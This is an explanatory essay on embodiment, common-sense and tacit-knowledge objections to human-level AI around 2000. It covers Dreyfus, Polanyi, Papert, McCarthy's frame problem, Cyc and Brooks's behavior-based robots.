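# Embodiment, common sense and tacit knowledge as objections to human-level AI around 2000, and how they fared

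## What did the critics say machines would lack?

In the 1990s several prominent technologists forecast that computers would match human intelligence within a few decades. Critics from philosophy, robotics, sociology and the software business answered that the forecasts left out most of what makes people intelligent: a body, skills learned through practice, and a shared everyday understanding that nobody has managed to write down. These objections, which people often treat as one, lead to different predictions, so a machine can prove one wrong without refuting another.

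The forecasters gave dates. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots* (1999), predicted that robots would have roughly the mental powers of a lizard by 2010 and those of a human by 2040. According to the jacket of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), computers would exceed the brain's memory and computing power by 2020, with human attributes following soon after. Kurzweil said in an interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* that by 2029 it would be possible to scan a person's brain and re-create its workings in a computer. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008),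 he also predicted the software of intelligence for 2029.

These forecasts depended heavily on computer hardware, as Moravec's calculation shows. The image-processing circuitry of the retina detects edges and motion in about a million small regions, roughly ten times a second in each. From his own work on robot vision, Moravec estimated that a program needs at least 100 instructions per detection, so matching this 0.02 grams of tissue would take a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much, so he put its power at 100 trillion instructions a second, in round numbers, and judged that computers would reach that level in 30 or 40 years.

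A figure like that specifies how fast the machine must run, but not what it would have to know or how it would acquire that knowledge. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) pressed Moravec on this point in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. He wrote that many AI researchers thought their problems were hard because of how much a program had to know, and that faster processors would not obviously help with that.

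### Symbolic AI and its record by 2000

For decades, AI researchers mostly gave machines knowledge by writing it in by hand. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols and reasons over them with programmed rules. A program might store the statements that a cup is an open container, that this cup has coffee in it, and that liquid runs out of an open container when someone tips it, and derive from them that tipping the cup will spill the coffee. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first such programs in the 1950s, later generalized the method into a hypothesis. They held that anything intelligent will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and that any such system of sufficient size can be organized to be intelligent.

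The early results were impressive. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), a hostile but detailed history by the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, recounts that by 1956 Newell and Simon had a computer solving puzzles and proving theorems in elementary logic. Around 1970 Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU carried out typed English commands about a simulated world of toy blocks. Researchers hoped to make these small worlds gradually more realistic and then join them up, but nobody managed it, and Winograd himself lost faith in the project. Chess went much better, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but chess is also a small world. Moravec had pointed out in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that computers were playing at grandmaster level when somebody typed in the moves, while robotics could offer only a complicated and unreliable machine for finding and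 moving the pieces.

Commercial hopes rested on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Investors put large sums into them in the 1980s and lost much of the money. In *Why I Think I Will Win*, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor (2002) called these systems fragile (the usual term is "brittle") and able at best to deal with facts in narrow and rigid domains. For example, a program with excellent rules about infections may have no way to infer that a dead patient needs no antibiotics.

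Kapor had a bet against Kurzweil, and Hubert Dreyfus had been predicting failure since the 1960s, so neither is a neutral witness. But Moravec, on the other side, wrote that robotics had "failed rather completely" to live up to the predictions of the 1950s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls thinking in the late 1970s that an effort on the scale of the weapons laboratories could produce the necessary computing power in about twenty years. That effort was never made, so this was not quite a failed prediction, but by the mid-1980s he expected to wait until 2020 or 2030. Vinge reported a complaint that AI enthusiasts had already been making claims like his for thirty years.

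So skepticism was reasonable in 2000, but some skeptics concluded more than the record supported. The record was good evidence that programmers could not write human understanding into a machine by hand, and much weaker evidence that a machine could not get it some other way. The Dreyfus brothers saw this, and in 1988 they again considered neural networks, which learn from examples and need no programmed rules about their subject, a real possibility.

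### The things said to be missing

*Common sense* is the everyday knowledge of things, people and situations that adults share and seldom state. Anyone who hears that a friend dropped a jar of honey on the kitchen floor knows without asking that there may be glass in the honey and that the friend is annoyed.

Hubert Dreyfus thought common sense rests on what he called *the background*, the skills, practices and concerns against which anything makes sense to a person. For example, people in an elevator space themselves out and face the door. They would notice at once if a stranger stood nose to nose with them, yet hardly anyone has learned a rule about this, or could state one that also covers a packed elevator and an elevator shared with one's own child. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suspected that common sense is know-how, meaning that people know what to do in a vast number of particular cases and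 may have no underlying theory to write out. If it consists of facts instead, a patient enough team could in principle list them.

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people use but do not, or cannot, put into words. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who begins *The Tacit Dimension* with the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example is cycling. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962) he remarks that a cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride happily. People can also recognise a face without being able to describe it well. The British police of the time kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness. The likeness served only as one clue among others, although the same witness might pick out the man himself at an identification parade.

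Polanyi explained this by how attention works. A person who attends to a whole, such as a face or a stroke in a ball game, relies on many particulars without attending to them. Shifting attention to the particulars spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball. The person therefore cannot describe the particulars.

Other people may be able to explain a skill that its practitioners cannot. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and that somebody might discover how cyclists balance. His point was that cyclists knew how to balance before any such discovery. People's inability to state a skill therefore does not by itself show that a machine cannot acquire it. A critic also needs a premise about where the machine gets its knowledge, and Kapor supplied one. Kurzweil planned for machines to read scanned books, and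 Kapor argued that tacit knowledge is what never got into the books.

*Embodiment* means having a body that senses and acts, and thinking in ways shaped by that body. A hiker can see at a glance that a boulder is too high to step onto, and that judgment depends on the length of the hiker's legs.

*Situatedness* means acting on what one senses of the surroundings now, rather than on a stored description of them. Someone crossing a crowded station steps around people as they appear, because a plan made at the entrance would soon be out of date. A machine that works from a stored description faces the *frame problem* of telling what is relevant, or what has changed, without checking everything it has stored.

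*Grounding* is the connection between words or symbols and the things they are about. A child who has bitten into a lemon can connect the word "sour" with a taste. Someone who looks up a word in a dictionary written entirely in a language they don't know finds only more unfamiliar words. Polanyi did not use the term "grounding", but he compared words to pointers, which mean something only while a person relies on them to attend to something else. He suggested that if someone repeats "table" twenty times while attending to the movement of their lips, the word loses its meaning. His account raises the question of what else a computer with no senses could attend to when it uses a word.

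### The critics and their quarrels

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley who began his attack on AI while teaching at MIT in the 1960s, argued that everyday understanding cannot be broken down into facts and rules. He drew on the phenomenologists Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who described how people experience the world. Brey (2001) observes that they wrote about science and technology in rather general terms, and that Dreyfus used their work to reach specific conclusions. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, pioneered behavior-based robotics, which builds robots from layers of simple links between sensing and acting, without a central model of the world. The sociologist of science Harry Collins reworked Polanyi's idea and distinguished three meanings of tacit knowledge. Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, argued that a computer without human experiences could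 not pass for a person in conversation.

The critics disagreed with one another. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, called Brooks's approach an important advance but objected that the robots, like ants, respond only to fixed features of their environment. Collins in turn criticized Dreyfus for overemphasizing the individual's body and underemphasizing the society whose language a person grows up speaking. If Collins is right, it matters less that a machine lacks a human body than that it hasn't been raised in a human society.

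### Three claims, and what would count against them

The *necessity claim* is that no machine without a body and lived experience can reach human-level ability. Kapor put it bluntly: "Without human experiences, a computer cannot fool a smart judge". The claim is interesting when applied to things that a bodiless system could do in principle, such as talking, planning or giving practical advice, because it implies that the system will fall short even there. Nobody disputes that a machine needs some kind of body to lift a box.

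A bodiless machine that matched adults across open-ended conversation and practical questions, including questions unlike any in the texts it learned from, would refute the necessity claim. Failures would support the claim if they clustered around physical and bodily matters and stayed there as the machines improved at everything else. One clear success would be stronger evidence than a run of failures, because failures up to some date do little to show that machines will never succeed. A defender can correctly reply that people with bodies wrote the texts, but this changes the claim to the much weaker one that somebody, somewhere, must have a body.

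The *route claim* holds that building robots is the practical way to reach human-level ability. It compares research programs, so the relevant evidence is which program gets there first. The claim would gain support if machines that learned by moving about and handling things overtook the others at reasoning and conversation, and lose it if machines trained on text got there first, especially if roboticists then borrowed from them.

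Moravec believed the route claim and was still optimistic about AI. In his reply to Hanson, he wrote that Newell, Simon and their followers had made a "giant mistake" in trying to skim off "the conscious surface of human thought", and he proposed to evolve robots from the bottom up, as evolution had built the brain. Brooks is harder to place. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, he calls perception and mobility "a necessary basis" for higher intellect, which is close to the necessity claim, and concludes that one should start by modeling simpler animals, which is the route claim. Robots could still be the best place to start even if higher intellect doesn't require perception and mobility.

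The *understanding claim* holds that a machine without a body does not understand, even if it matches human performance. Test scores cannot refute this, because the claim is compatible with any score. Arguments about what understanding is can bear on it, and perhaps so can evidence about how the machine arrives at its answers, such as whether it strings together remembered phrases or keeps track of the things it is talking about. Kurzweil took a similar view of consciousness. He wrote in *Scientific American* that no objective test could settle whether a machine is conscious, and that people would accept a machine's claim to be conscious anyway.

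Suppose someone asks a language model (a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions) how to carry a full cup of coffee upstairs. The model, which has never held a cup, recommends pouring a little out first and keeping one hand free for the rail. Told that the person has a broken wrist, it recommends a lidded flask in a shoulder bag. If it does as well as an adult on a wide range of such questions, that counts against the necessity claim as far as practical advice goes. It also counts against the route claim, since nobody had to build a robot to get the answers. It doesn't affect the understanding claim, because defenders of that claim never doubted that a machine could produce the right words. They will say that "hot" means nothing to a system that coffee cannot scald.

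Suppose the same model now controls a robot, and the robot drops the cup on the third step. The advice was still good, so the failure does not support the necessity claim about advice. It suggests that text did not supply what the robot needed to carry the cup. Whether practice with real cups is the best way to supply it is a route question about a different ability. If the robot reaches the landing without spilling, that does not refute the necessity claim either, because this machine has a body.

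## Can common sense be written down as rules?

Hubert Dreyfus argued for almost thirty years that common sense cannot be written down as rules. He began in the 1960s, when the RAND Corporation, a research organization with its own AI program, hired him as a philosophical consultant. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in 1965, he warned that anyone trying to program everyday judgment would run into endless facts, endless rules and circular definitions. RAND released the report over the objections of Newell and Simon, according to *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001). Dreyfus's book *What Computers Can't Do* followed in 1972. Its last edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), contains the fullest version of his argument. There he declared symbolic AI a dead end, though he added that nobody had proved it impossible.

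### Four assumptions

Dreyfus concluded that researchers stayed so confident, even as their programs kept stalling, because they took four things for granted. The *biological assumption* is that the brain processes information in discrete steps, with something like on/off switches. The *psychological assumption* is that the mind processes pieces of information by following formal rules. The *epistemological assumption* is that formal rules can express whatever people understand, and that a computer can use those rules to do what people do. The *ontological assumption* is that the world consists of independent facts, each with the same meaning in every situation.

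He left the biological assumption to neuroscientists, though he thought the evidence was already against it. Even if true, it wouldn't have helped AI much, since a brain made of randomly wired switches need not contain anything like a program of rules.

The epistemological assumption matters most, as the example of cycling shows. A cyclist stays upright by riding along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Dreyfus saw no reason to think that cyclists follow this formula, even unconsciously, so the psychological assumption looks wrong about cycling. But that might not matter to an engineer, because if the formula is right, perhaps a robot can use it even if cyclists don't.

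Dreyfus argued that a general description of what people can do, one that leaves out the situation, is a poor guide to doing it in a particular situation. Linguists of the time had rules that separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, which looked like a major success for formal methods. But a machine that converses also needs rules for using sentences, and Dreyfus doubted that anyone could write those. For example, "The idea is in the pen" makes sense in a conversation about promising authors. Rules about what fits into a pigpen, a playpen and a fountain pen would not help a program interpret the sentence, because an idea has no size.

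The brain is a physical object, so a big enough computer could produce human behavior without rules for common sense, by solving the equations of the brain's physics and chemistry. Dreyfus granted this in principle, though he suspected the calculation was too large for any possible computer. He pointed out that such a machine would be processing facts about molecules, whereas AI researchers were trying to process facts about pens and authors. His objection was therefore to programs that reason from stated facts about the everyday world, not to computers in general.

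### The jockey and the goldenrod

Dreyfus accepted that a program that picks winners at the races might do better than the average handicapper, a person who rates horses for betting. The program would know what is on the racing form, which is each horse's age, jockey, past performance and competition. But other things sometimes decide a race. Dreyfus's examples were a horse that is allergic to goldenrod and a jockey who has just had a fight with the owner. *Dreyfus Class Presentation* (1998), a set of teaching notes, gives the allergy to the jockey instead, and that version is easy to work through.

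The programmer starts with the rule "back the jockey with the best record". But that jockey is allergic to goldenrod, which is growing beside the track, so the programmer adds a second rule: if a jockey is allergic to something at the track, lower the estimate of the jockey's chances. That rule fails if the jockey took a tablet this morning, if it rained all night and there is no pollen in the air, or if the allergy only causes a rash. The programmer therefore needs a rule about when the allergy rule applies, and an exception for tablets fails if the tablet makes people drowsy. Each rule is easy to write, but somebody has to think of it beforehand, and each has its own conditions.

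Brey gives a version of the regress for language. A program needs a rule to tell whether "hot" means spicy or high in temperature. A sensible rule is to choose "spicy" if the text has mentioned a peppery dish. But an article about Mexican food can also warn that the plate is hot, and a rule for that exception will have exceptions too.

Even if a program has the right rule stored, it must still find that rule when it is needed. In an elaboration that Dreyfus quotes at length, the philosopher Charles Taylor supposes that the jockey's mother died yesterday. The program may well store the fact that people often do less than their best after a death in the family, but nobody would have thought to label that fact "horse racing". If the program instead looks up everything connected with its key concepts, "horse" and "man" will lead it to centaurs. It will also find that the jockey's second cousin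 has become dogcatcher in another city, and will have to work out whether that affects the race. A program that checks everything will never finish, but one that skips whole classes of facts will sometimes miss a fact that matters.

Taken strictly, the regress argument proves too much. A computer does not need a rule for applying its rules, because the regress always stops at some point where its circuits simply act, much as a person's neurons do. But the argument does establish a weaker point that is still quite damaging to hand-written programs. The programmer chooses in advance where the regress stops, and in some situations that choice will be wrong.

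### How people know what matters

Dreyfus thought that people avoid this because they never start from a neutral list of facts. The weight of the pieces never occurs to a chess player, so he doesn't have to reject it as irrelevant, though it would occur to someone who manufactures chess sets. A bettor who is trying to pick a winner, and has some idea of what it is like to try hard and fail, reads in the obituaries that the jockey's mother has died and sees at once what it means for the race. Taylor adds that a handicapper who has ridden horses will have a finer sense of what can go wrong, but even a gangster who has never left the city has some grasp of it.

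Needs and bodies matter because they determine what people are concerned about. In Taylor's example, a man among thugs notices the bulge in one thug's pocket and a fist that might swing at his face. His fear is part of how he sees the scene; he doesn't first list its contents and then assign each item a level of danger.

Skill does the same job in calmer surroundings. People who walk into an ordinary room ignore the dust, unless they are janitors, and ignore whether the windows are open, unless it is hot. Dreyfus put this down to years of crawling and walking around rooms. He contrasted it with the drawing room of a seventeenth-century nobleman, where a modern visitor might know plenty of facts about the furniture and still have no idea what to pay attention to or how to behave. (With his brother Stuart he later described five stages by which a learner passes from following rules to this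 kind of direct response.)

This is a persuasive account of what noticing feels like, but it is much less clear that it explains how noticing works, and Dreyfus knew that. Critics told him that some mechanism must produce the experience and that symbols and rules were the only candidate anyone had. In the 1980s he and his brother suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations and match new ones against them. Dreyfus later admitted that this was vague and implausible, and that nobody had found anything like a hologram in the brain.

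The role of the body is also unclear. Brey points out that Dreyfus might mean that intelligence is spread through the whole body, or only that it needs a body in order to develop. The first is implausible for abstract thought, because people who lose limbs or become paralyzed can still reason. The second is more plausible, since children's first use of words and numbers is closely tied to things they see and handle. But it is a claim about how humans come to think, and showing that a machine must learn to think in the same way would take a further argument.

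### Papert's reply

Four years before the book appeared, the mathematician Seymour Papert, one of the leaders of AI research at MIT, wrote a long and angry answer to Dreyfus's early papers. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused him of believing that no method exists because he could not imagine one.

Some of Papert's examples are hard to answer. Dreyfus had argued that a computer cannot use context to interpret words, because the context is itself made of words, so the machine would have to interpret every word before it could interpret any. Papert replied with a pair of equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, yet a schoolchild can work out that x is 100 and y is 1. Dreyfus had also complained that computers take too long to search long lists. Papert remarked that Dreyfus wrote as if a machine had to read the entire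 telephone directory to find a number.

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged for him to play one that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. He protested that he had been describing the programs of the day and had made no prediction. That may be so, but he had also used the poor play of those programs as evidence that AI was near a limit.

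Papert said that Dreyfus's horse-race example held the machine to a standard that no person meets. Dreyfus had argued that a program which leaves out possibly relevant facts will sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert replied that the same is true of any human who is not superhumanly quick and well informed. This is a good reply to the sentence as he quotes it, but in the book the sentence goes on to specify a human "to whom the same information was available". Dreyfus expected the handicapper to see that the allergy mattered once somebody mentioned it, not to know about it already. Papert's memo doesn't propose a way to make a program do that.

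AI researchers largely did not address this point. Looking back in the 1980s, Allen Newell described Dreyfus's central objection as the claim that nobody can break the context of human action down into discrete elements. He conceded, in a passage that Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote, that the published answers "have simply not engaged this issue".

Papert had a testable rival explanation of why the programs were so limited. He thought that intelligence emerges from knowledge and operations on knowledge, so a truly intelligent system would have to be large, and the early programs were tiny. He asked whether a program that plays chess badly does so because it is a computer or only because it knows so little. He thought the real barriers were a lack of money and a shortage of talented people. He had a point about size. Ross Quillian's model of word meanings, one of the better-known programs of the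 1960s, held definitions of only 50 or 60 words, while Marvin Minsky, Papert's colleague at MIT, guessed that great intelligence would need a million facts.

### McCarthy and the frame problem

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought that the field needed a better logic. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, McCarthy wrote that his approach to AI required a formal theory of how people choose means to ends in ordinary life, and that none yet existed. He spent much of his career trying to develop one.

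One of the first obstacles was the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969. Suppose a program has an axiom that painting a block changes its color. This axiom doesn't imply anything about where the block is afterward, so the programmer has to add that painting a block doesn't change its position, its weight, or the color of the block next to it. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties, this could mean nearly 100,000 extra axioms, almost all stating that an action leaves a property unchanged.

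McCarthy's remedy was to let the program draw conclusions that it could later withdraw. In his method, called circumscription, the programmer writes that the jockey with the best record will win unless something about the race is abnormal. The program then assumes that nothing is abnormal except where its information implies otherwise. It doesn't have to rule out goldenrod, drowsiness and bereavement one at a time. If it learns that the jockey is sick, and it has an axiom that makes sickness an abnormality, it withdraws the forecast. This answers part of Dreyfus's argument, because a usable rule does not need a complete list of exceptions.

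Common-sense rules were harder to get right than they looked. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a story in which somebody loads a gun, waits and then fires it at a man. A standard set of axioms allowed the expected conclusion, that the man dies. It also allowed the conclusion that the gun became unloaded during the wait and the man lived, because that version has no more abnormalities than the expected one. Logicians found repairs, and during the 1990s they more or less solved the frame problem in this narrow sense, for situations already described in the right terms.

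Dreyfus was worried about the wider problem of relevance, which circumscription does little to solve. It lets a program draw a conclusion from an axiom that connects sickness with riding, but somebody still has to write that axiom, and the program still has to find it.

### Cyc

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write common sense down as axioms. His project, Cyc, started with a ten-year plan at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Texas. Lenat agreed with critics that AI had stalled, and he thought his colleagues had avoided the obvious remedy because it was so laborious. Cyc was to contain what an encyclopedia leaves out because its readers already know it. Dreyfus gives examples of this "consensus knowledge", such as that George Bush, then the president, wears underwear, and that when he is in Washington, his left foot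 is there too.

Staff entered this knowledge as *assertions*, statements in a formal language that a program can combine. Cyc could use the assertions that Fido is a dog, that dogs are animals and that dead animals stay dead to infer that if Fido died last year, he will not be barking tonight. The assertions had to work for any purpose, since Lenat believed that categories chosen for one task would restrict what the builders could do later.

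A collection like this soon contradicts itself. For example, it can include both that vampires don't exist and that Dracula is a vampire. Cyc dealt with this by dividing its assertions into contexts, called microtheories, each with its own background assumptions. Vampires could exist in the microtheory for the novel but not in the one for everyday biology. The program answered a question using one microtheory and the more general ones above it, which also saved it from searching everything it had. The arrangement is ingenious, but something still has to decide which microtheory a question belongs to. Lenat planned to include knowledge about which microtheories are reasonable in which circumstances, but Dreyfus saw that as just the next step in the regress.

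Lenat and Dreyfus drew different conclusions from the same examples. One of Lenat's was "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." A reader takes "it" to be the dog. If the second sentence is "She pressed her nose up against it", then "it" is the window. Lenat used this to show how much knowledge it takes to understand a simple text. Dreyfus thought that readers get the answer by imagining how they would feel and what they would do in front of the shop window. Lenat replied that Cyc could describe perception, emotion and movement in enough detail to reason about people who have them. This reply was coherent, but it could be tested only by building the system.

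Lenat's milestone for Cyc was that it could understand books and articles, answer questions about them and add to its own knowledge by reading, so that people would no longer have to enter every assertion by what he called "brain surgery". In a television documentary of the early 1990s, he gave the project a 60 percent chance of success. Dreyfus, who appeared in the same program, wrote that symbolic AI would very probably be over by the end of the century.

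Cyc easily reached the size that early researchers had thought sufficient. In 1995 Lenat reported about a million hand-written axioms, matching Minsky's figure, after roughly a hundred person-years of work. By then a company, Cycorp, had taken over the project, which continued for decades. In a 2025 history of the project, the writer Yuxi Liu put the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Cycorp's customers included the Cleveland Clinic, where medical researchers used Cyc to find patients who fitted their studies. But Cyc never reached the point where reading took over from hand entry, and it never had anything like the general common sense it was meant to have.

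### Asking the public

If Cyc's only problem was that its small staff of specialists wrote too slowly, volunteers could help. In 2000 a group at the MIT Media Lab under Push Singh launched Open Mind Common Sense, a website where anyone could enter obvious facts in plain English. By 2002 it had collected about 450,000 statements. In about two years, volunteers had written nearly half as many entries as Cyc's staff had in eleven.

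The two kinds of entry aren't really comparable. Cyc's axioms were precise enough for a program to draw long chains of conclusions from them. A volunteer's sentence such as "people sleep at night" is true enough for conversation, but a program that takes it literally will be wrong about nurses who work night shifts. The volunteers' sentences went into a network of linked concepts called ConceptNet, which proved useful for guessing what a text is about or which ideas go together, but did not give any machine even a child's common sense.

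### Was it impossible, or only slow?

Defenders of Cyc could always say that it needed more assertions, but this gets less convincing as the number grows. Minsky's guess was a million facts, and Cyc passed it by a factor of about thirty. If the only problem with hand-coding had been that it was slow, each million assertions should have made the next million easier to add, since the point was for Cyc to learn to read. That doesn't seem to have happened. Papert's diagnosis that the early programs failed because they were ignorant looks incomplete at best, because Cyc was not ignorant in any ordinary sense and still lacked common sense.

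This does not confirm the regress argument, though. The argument implies that the system will have the relevant facts but be unable to pick them out, and that the problem will get worse as the system grows. Dreyfus pointed out that people recall what matters more easily as they learn more about a situation, whereas a program of this kind has to search longer. Lenat admitted that search programs naturally slow down as they grow, often explosively. But Cyc's engineers kept the slowdown within bounds, partly with contexts and partly with special-purpose reasoning modules for common types of question (more than a thousand of them, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2023).

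The outcome also had more ordinary causes, since translating English into Cyc's formal language took trained people and a great deal of time. Cycorp seldom let outsiders test the system, so it is hard to tell how many of its failures came from missing facts and how many from an inability to find the right ones. Without that breakdown, nobody can tell how much the regress contributed.

Cyc's record does support Dreyfus's other claim, that common sense is largely know-how. He suggested that there may be no set of facts about water, for example, that is true in every context and adequate for dealing with it, and that children play with water for years because they are learning thousands of typical cases. If he is right, people who write down what they know about water will leave out most of it, however many people contribute and however long they take. This fits both Cyc and Open Mind Common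 Sense fairly well. Dreyfus's claim also leaves open whether a machine could learn the cases for itself.

### What Dreyfus predicted for machines that learn

By the late 1980s many researchers had moved to neural networks, which adjust the strengths of their internal connections until they give the right responses to a set of examples. The regress argument doesn't apply to these networks, because no programmer writes rules about the subject matter. A network on a digital computer still follows rules of arithmetic, but Dreyfus had never objected to those. He welcomed networks as proof that intelligent behavior might not require a theory of the world, though he predicted that they would run into the common-sense problem too.

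His reason was that examples never determine how to treat new cases. A network must respond correctly to new cases "of the same type" as the old ones, but any new case resembles the old ones in countless ways. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus 1992) illustrates this with the story of a network that the army trained to spot tanks among trees. It did very well on photographs it had not seen before, then failed completely on a fresh batch. Somebody eventually noticed that all the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without tanks on a cloudy one. The network had learned to detect shadows, which separated the original pictures just as well as tanks did. The brothers call the story a legend, although Dreyfus told it as fact in his book of the same year.

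The brothers' prediction about what a network would need to generalize as people do varies between publications. In 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that *perhaps* it must have the size, architecture and initial connections of a human brain. They made a stronger claim about a network that learns humanlike associations from its own experience instead of learning associations that a trainer has specified. Such a network, they said, must share human "needs, desires, and emotions and have a humanlike body" with appropriate movements, abilities and vulnerability to injury. In their 1992 article they wrote, without the "perhaps", that a network must share the brain's size, architecture, initial connections and socialization. The book of the same year keeps the "perhaps".

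Dreyfus did not think a human trainer solved the problem. If a person picks the examples and says which answers are correct, the intelligence is the person's, and the network only stores it. When the world changes (he mentions the oil crisis of 1973), the network can't detect that its training is out of date, and the trainer may not know the new answers either. He was more hopeful about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a score. A backgammon program had recently used it to reach the level of a good human tournament player, after hundreds of thousands of games against itself. But backgammon has a score, whereas for everyday life someone would have to write a rule giving the immediate satisfaction from every possible action in every possible situation. People don't need such a rule, he said, because their needs and emotions give them a sense of what is appropriate.

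Dreyfus also thought the problem of relevance would return as a statistical problem. A learning program can count how often each feature of a situation affects the outcome. But some features matter only in combination or in certain situations, so the number of things to count grows exponentially. The brain seemed to manage this with hundreds of thousands of billions of adjustable connections, a scale he considered "far beyond current or foreseeable computers". Partly for this reason, he judged substantial progress toward brain-inspired AI highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. This part of his forecast is about hardware, and it could turn out wrong even if he was right about needs and bodies.

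The claim about needs and bodies is the interesting one because it extends the necessity claim from programmed machines to machines that learn. It would be seriously weakened by a network that had no body and nothing at stake but still generalized in ways people found sensible across everyday situations. However, the brothers had in mind networks that learn from cases chosen and marked by a trainer, and networks that learn from their own experiences. A network that learns by predicting text is not much like either, because no trainer tells it which associations to make and the experiences behind the text belong to the people who wrote it.

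## Does intelligence have to be built up from robots?

Rodney Brooks shared Dreyfus's low opinion of symbolic AI. To replace it, he planned to build complete robots about as clever as insects, get them working among people and furniture, and add abilities one at a time until the robots could think. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes this behavior-based approach. Brooks had finished the essay by 1987, when his laboratory at MIT already had a robot that worked this way.

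### The trouble with stored descriptions

Earlier robots sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, used it to plan and only then moved. The best known was Shakey, which researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built around 1970. Brooks explained in *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991) that Shakey worked only because its builders had carefully prepared its rooms. The rooms were bare except for large painted blocks and wedges, and dark baseboards helped the camera find where the walls met the floor. These robots could take one to five minutes, or longer, to complete a single round of sensing, planning and acting. Another, the Stanford Cart, lost track of its position when shadows moved with the sun.

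Brooks blamed the stored description. A robot trying to reach some bananas needs to know about boxes, bananas and what is above what, but deciding whether the bananas are rotten takes quite different knowledge, so no single description serves every task. Any description also goes out of date. Brooks argued instead that the world is its own best model, because it is always current and contains every detail. A robot need only sense the right parts of it often enough. Where this works, it avoids the frame problem, because a robot that stores no description of the room has nothing to update when somebody moves a chair.

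### Why start with insects?

Brooks got his order of work from evolution. By the dates in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990), single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, and the first fish only about 550 million years ago. Humans in roughly their present form go back 2.5 million years, agriculture 19,000 and writing less than 5,000. Brooks inferred that the hard part of intelligence is moving around in a changing world and sensing it well enough to survive. Language, expert knowledge and reasoning must be "all rather simple" for a creature that can already do that. (Moravec had a similar thought, now known as Moravec's paradox, that machines find adult reasoning easier than a small child's perception and movement.)

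The time evolution took to produce an ability is a poor measure of its difficulty, though, because evolution was not directed toward reasoning. Eyes evolved independently dozens of times and human language apparently only once, which suggests, if anything, that language was harder to evolve. Even if Brooks was right about which abilities are hard, engineers would not necessarily have to build those first.

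Brooks anticipated this last objection, that symbols were the great invention and AI could skip the "early morass" and start with them. He replied that mobile robots which relied on symbols had performed worse than his own, because symbols don't fit a robot's sensors and motors unless someone has carefully tied them together. This is good evidence about how to build robots, but much weaker evidence about systems that have no sensors or motors.

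Brooks called his general position the physical grounding hypothesis. It holds that a system can be intelligent only if its representations are grounded in the physical world, so the builder must connect it to the world through sensors and motors. He added that typed input and output do not count as such a connection, which seems to rule out a language model.

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) gave two reasons why machines should have bodies. First, a designer with a real robot cannot assume the difficulties away, as people do when they write that their simulated vision system is realistic. This is advice about research, and it supports the route claim. Second, Brooks thought that only contact with the world could ground a machine's symbols and so give meaning to its internal processing. This is closer to the understanding claim. A reader could accept either reason and reject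 the other.

Brooks was more careful than his slogans suggest about whether his approach was necessary for intelligence. He wrote that nobody could yet assume that either it or symbolic AI was necessary, and that for a while people could at most show that some approach was sufficient. He also called the physical grounding hypothesis an empirical claim that evidence could prove false.

### A robot meets a chair

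Brooks called his method of controlling robots the *subsumption architecture*. Each layer of the program connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behavior. The programmer gets one layer working, leaves it unchanged and adds another on top. Allen, the first robot Brooks built this way, had three layers and found its way with sonar, which measures the distance to an object by timing an echo.

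The bottom layer avoids obstacles. It treats every echo as a force that pushes the robot away and weakens with the square of the distance. The layer adds up these forces and moves the robot in the resulting direction if the total is large enough. A separate reflex stops the robot if it is driving forward and something is right in front of it. With only this layer running, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurry away.

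The middle layer makes the robot wander. About every ten seconds, it picks a random direction, adds the pushes from the obstacles, and sends the sum to the motors in place of the bottom layer's command. The top layer makes the robot explore by finding a distant open place and replacing the random direction with a heading toward it. The program then adds the pushes from the obstacles, as before.

A higher layer takes over by tapping into a wire that carries a lower layer's messages. Each message it sends replaces the lower layer's output for two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds on most of the robots, so it has to keep sending to stay in control. If a fault stops it, the lower layer's messages get through again almost at once. A robot that can no longer explore will therefore still wander, and one that can no longer wander will still get out of people's way.

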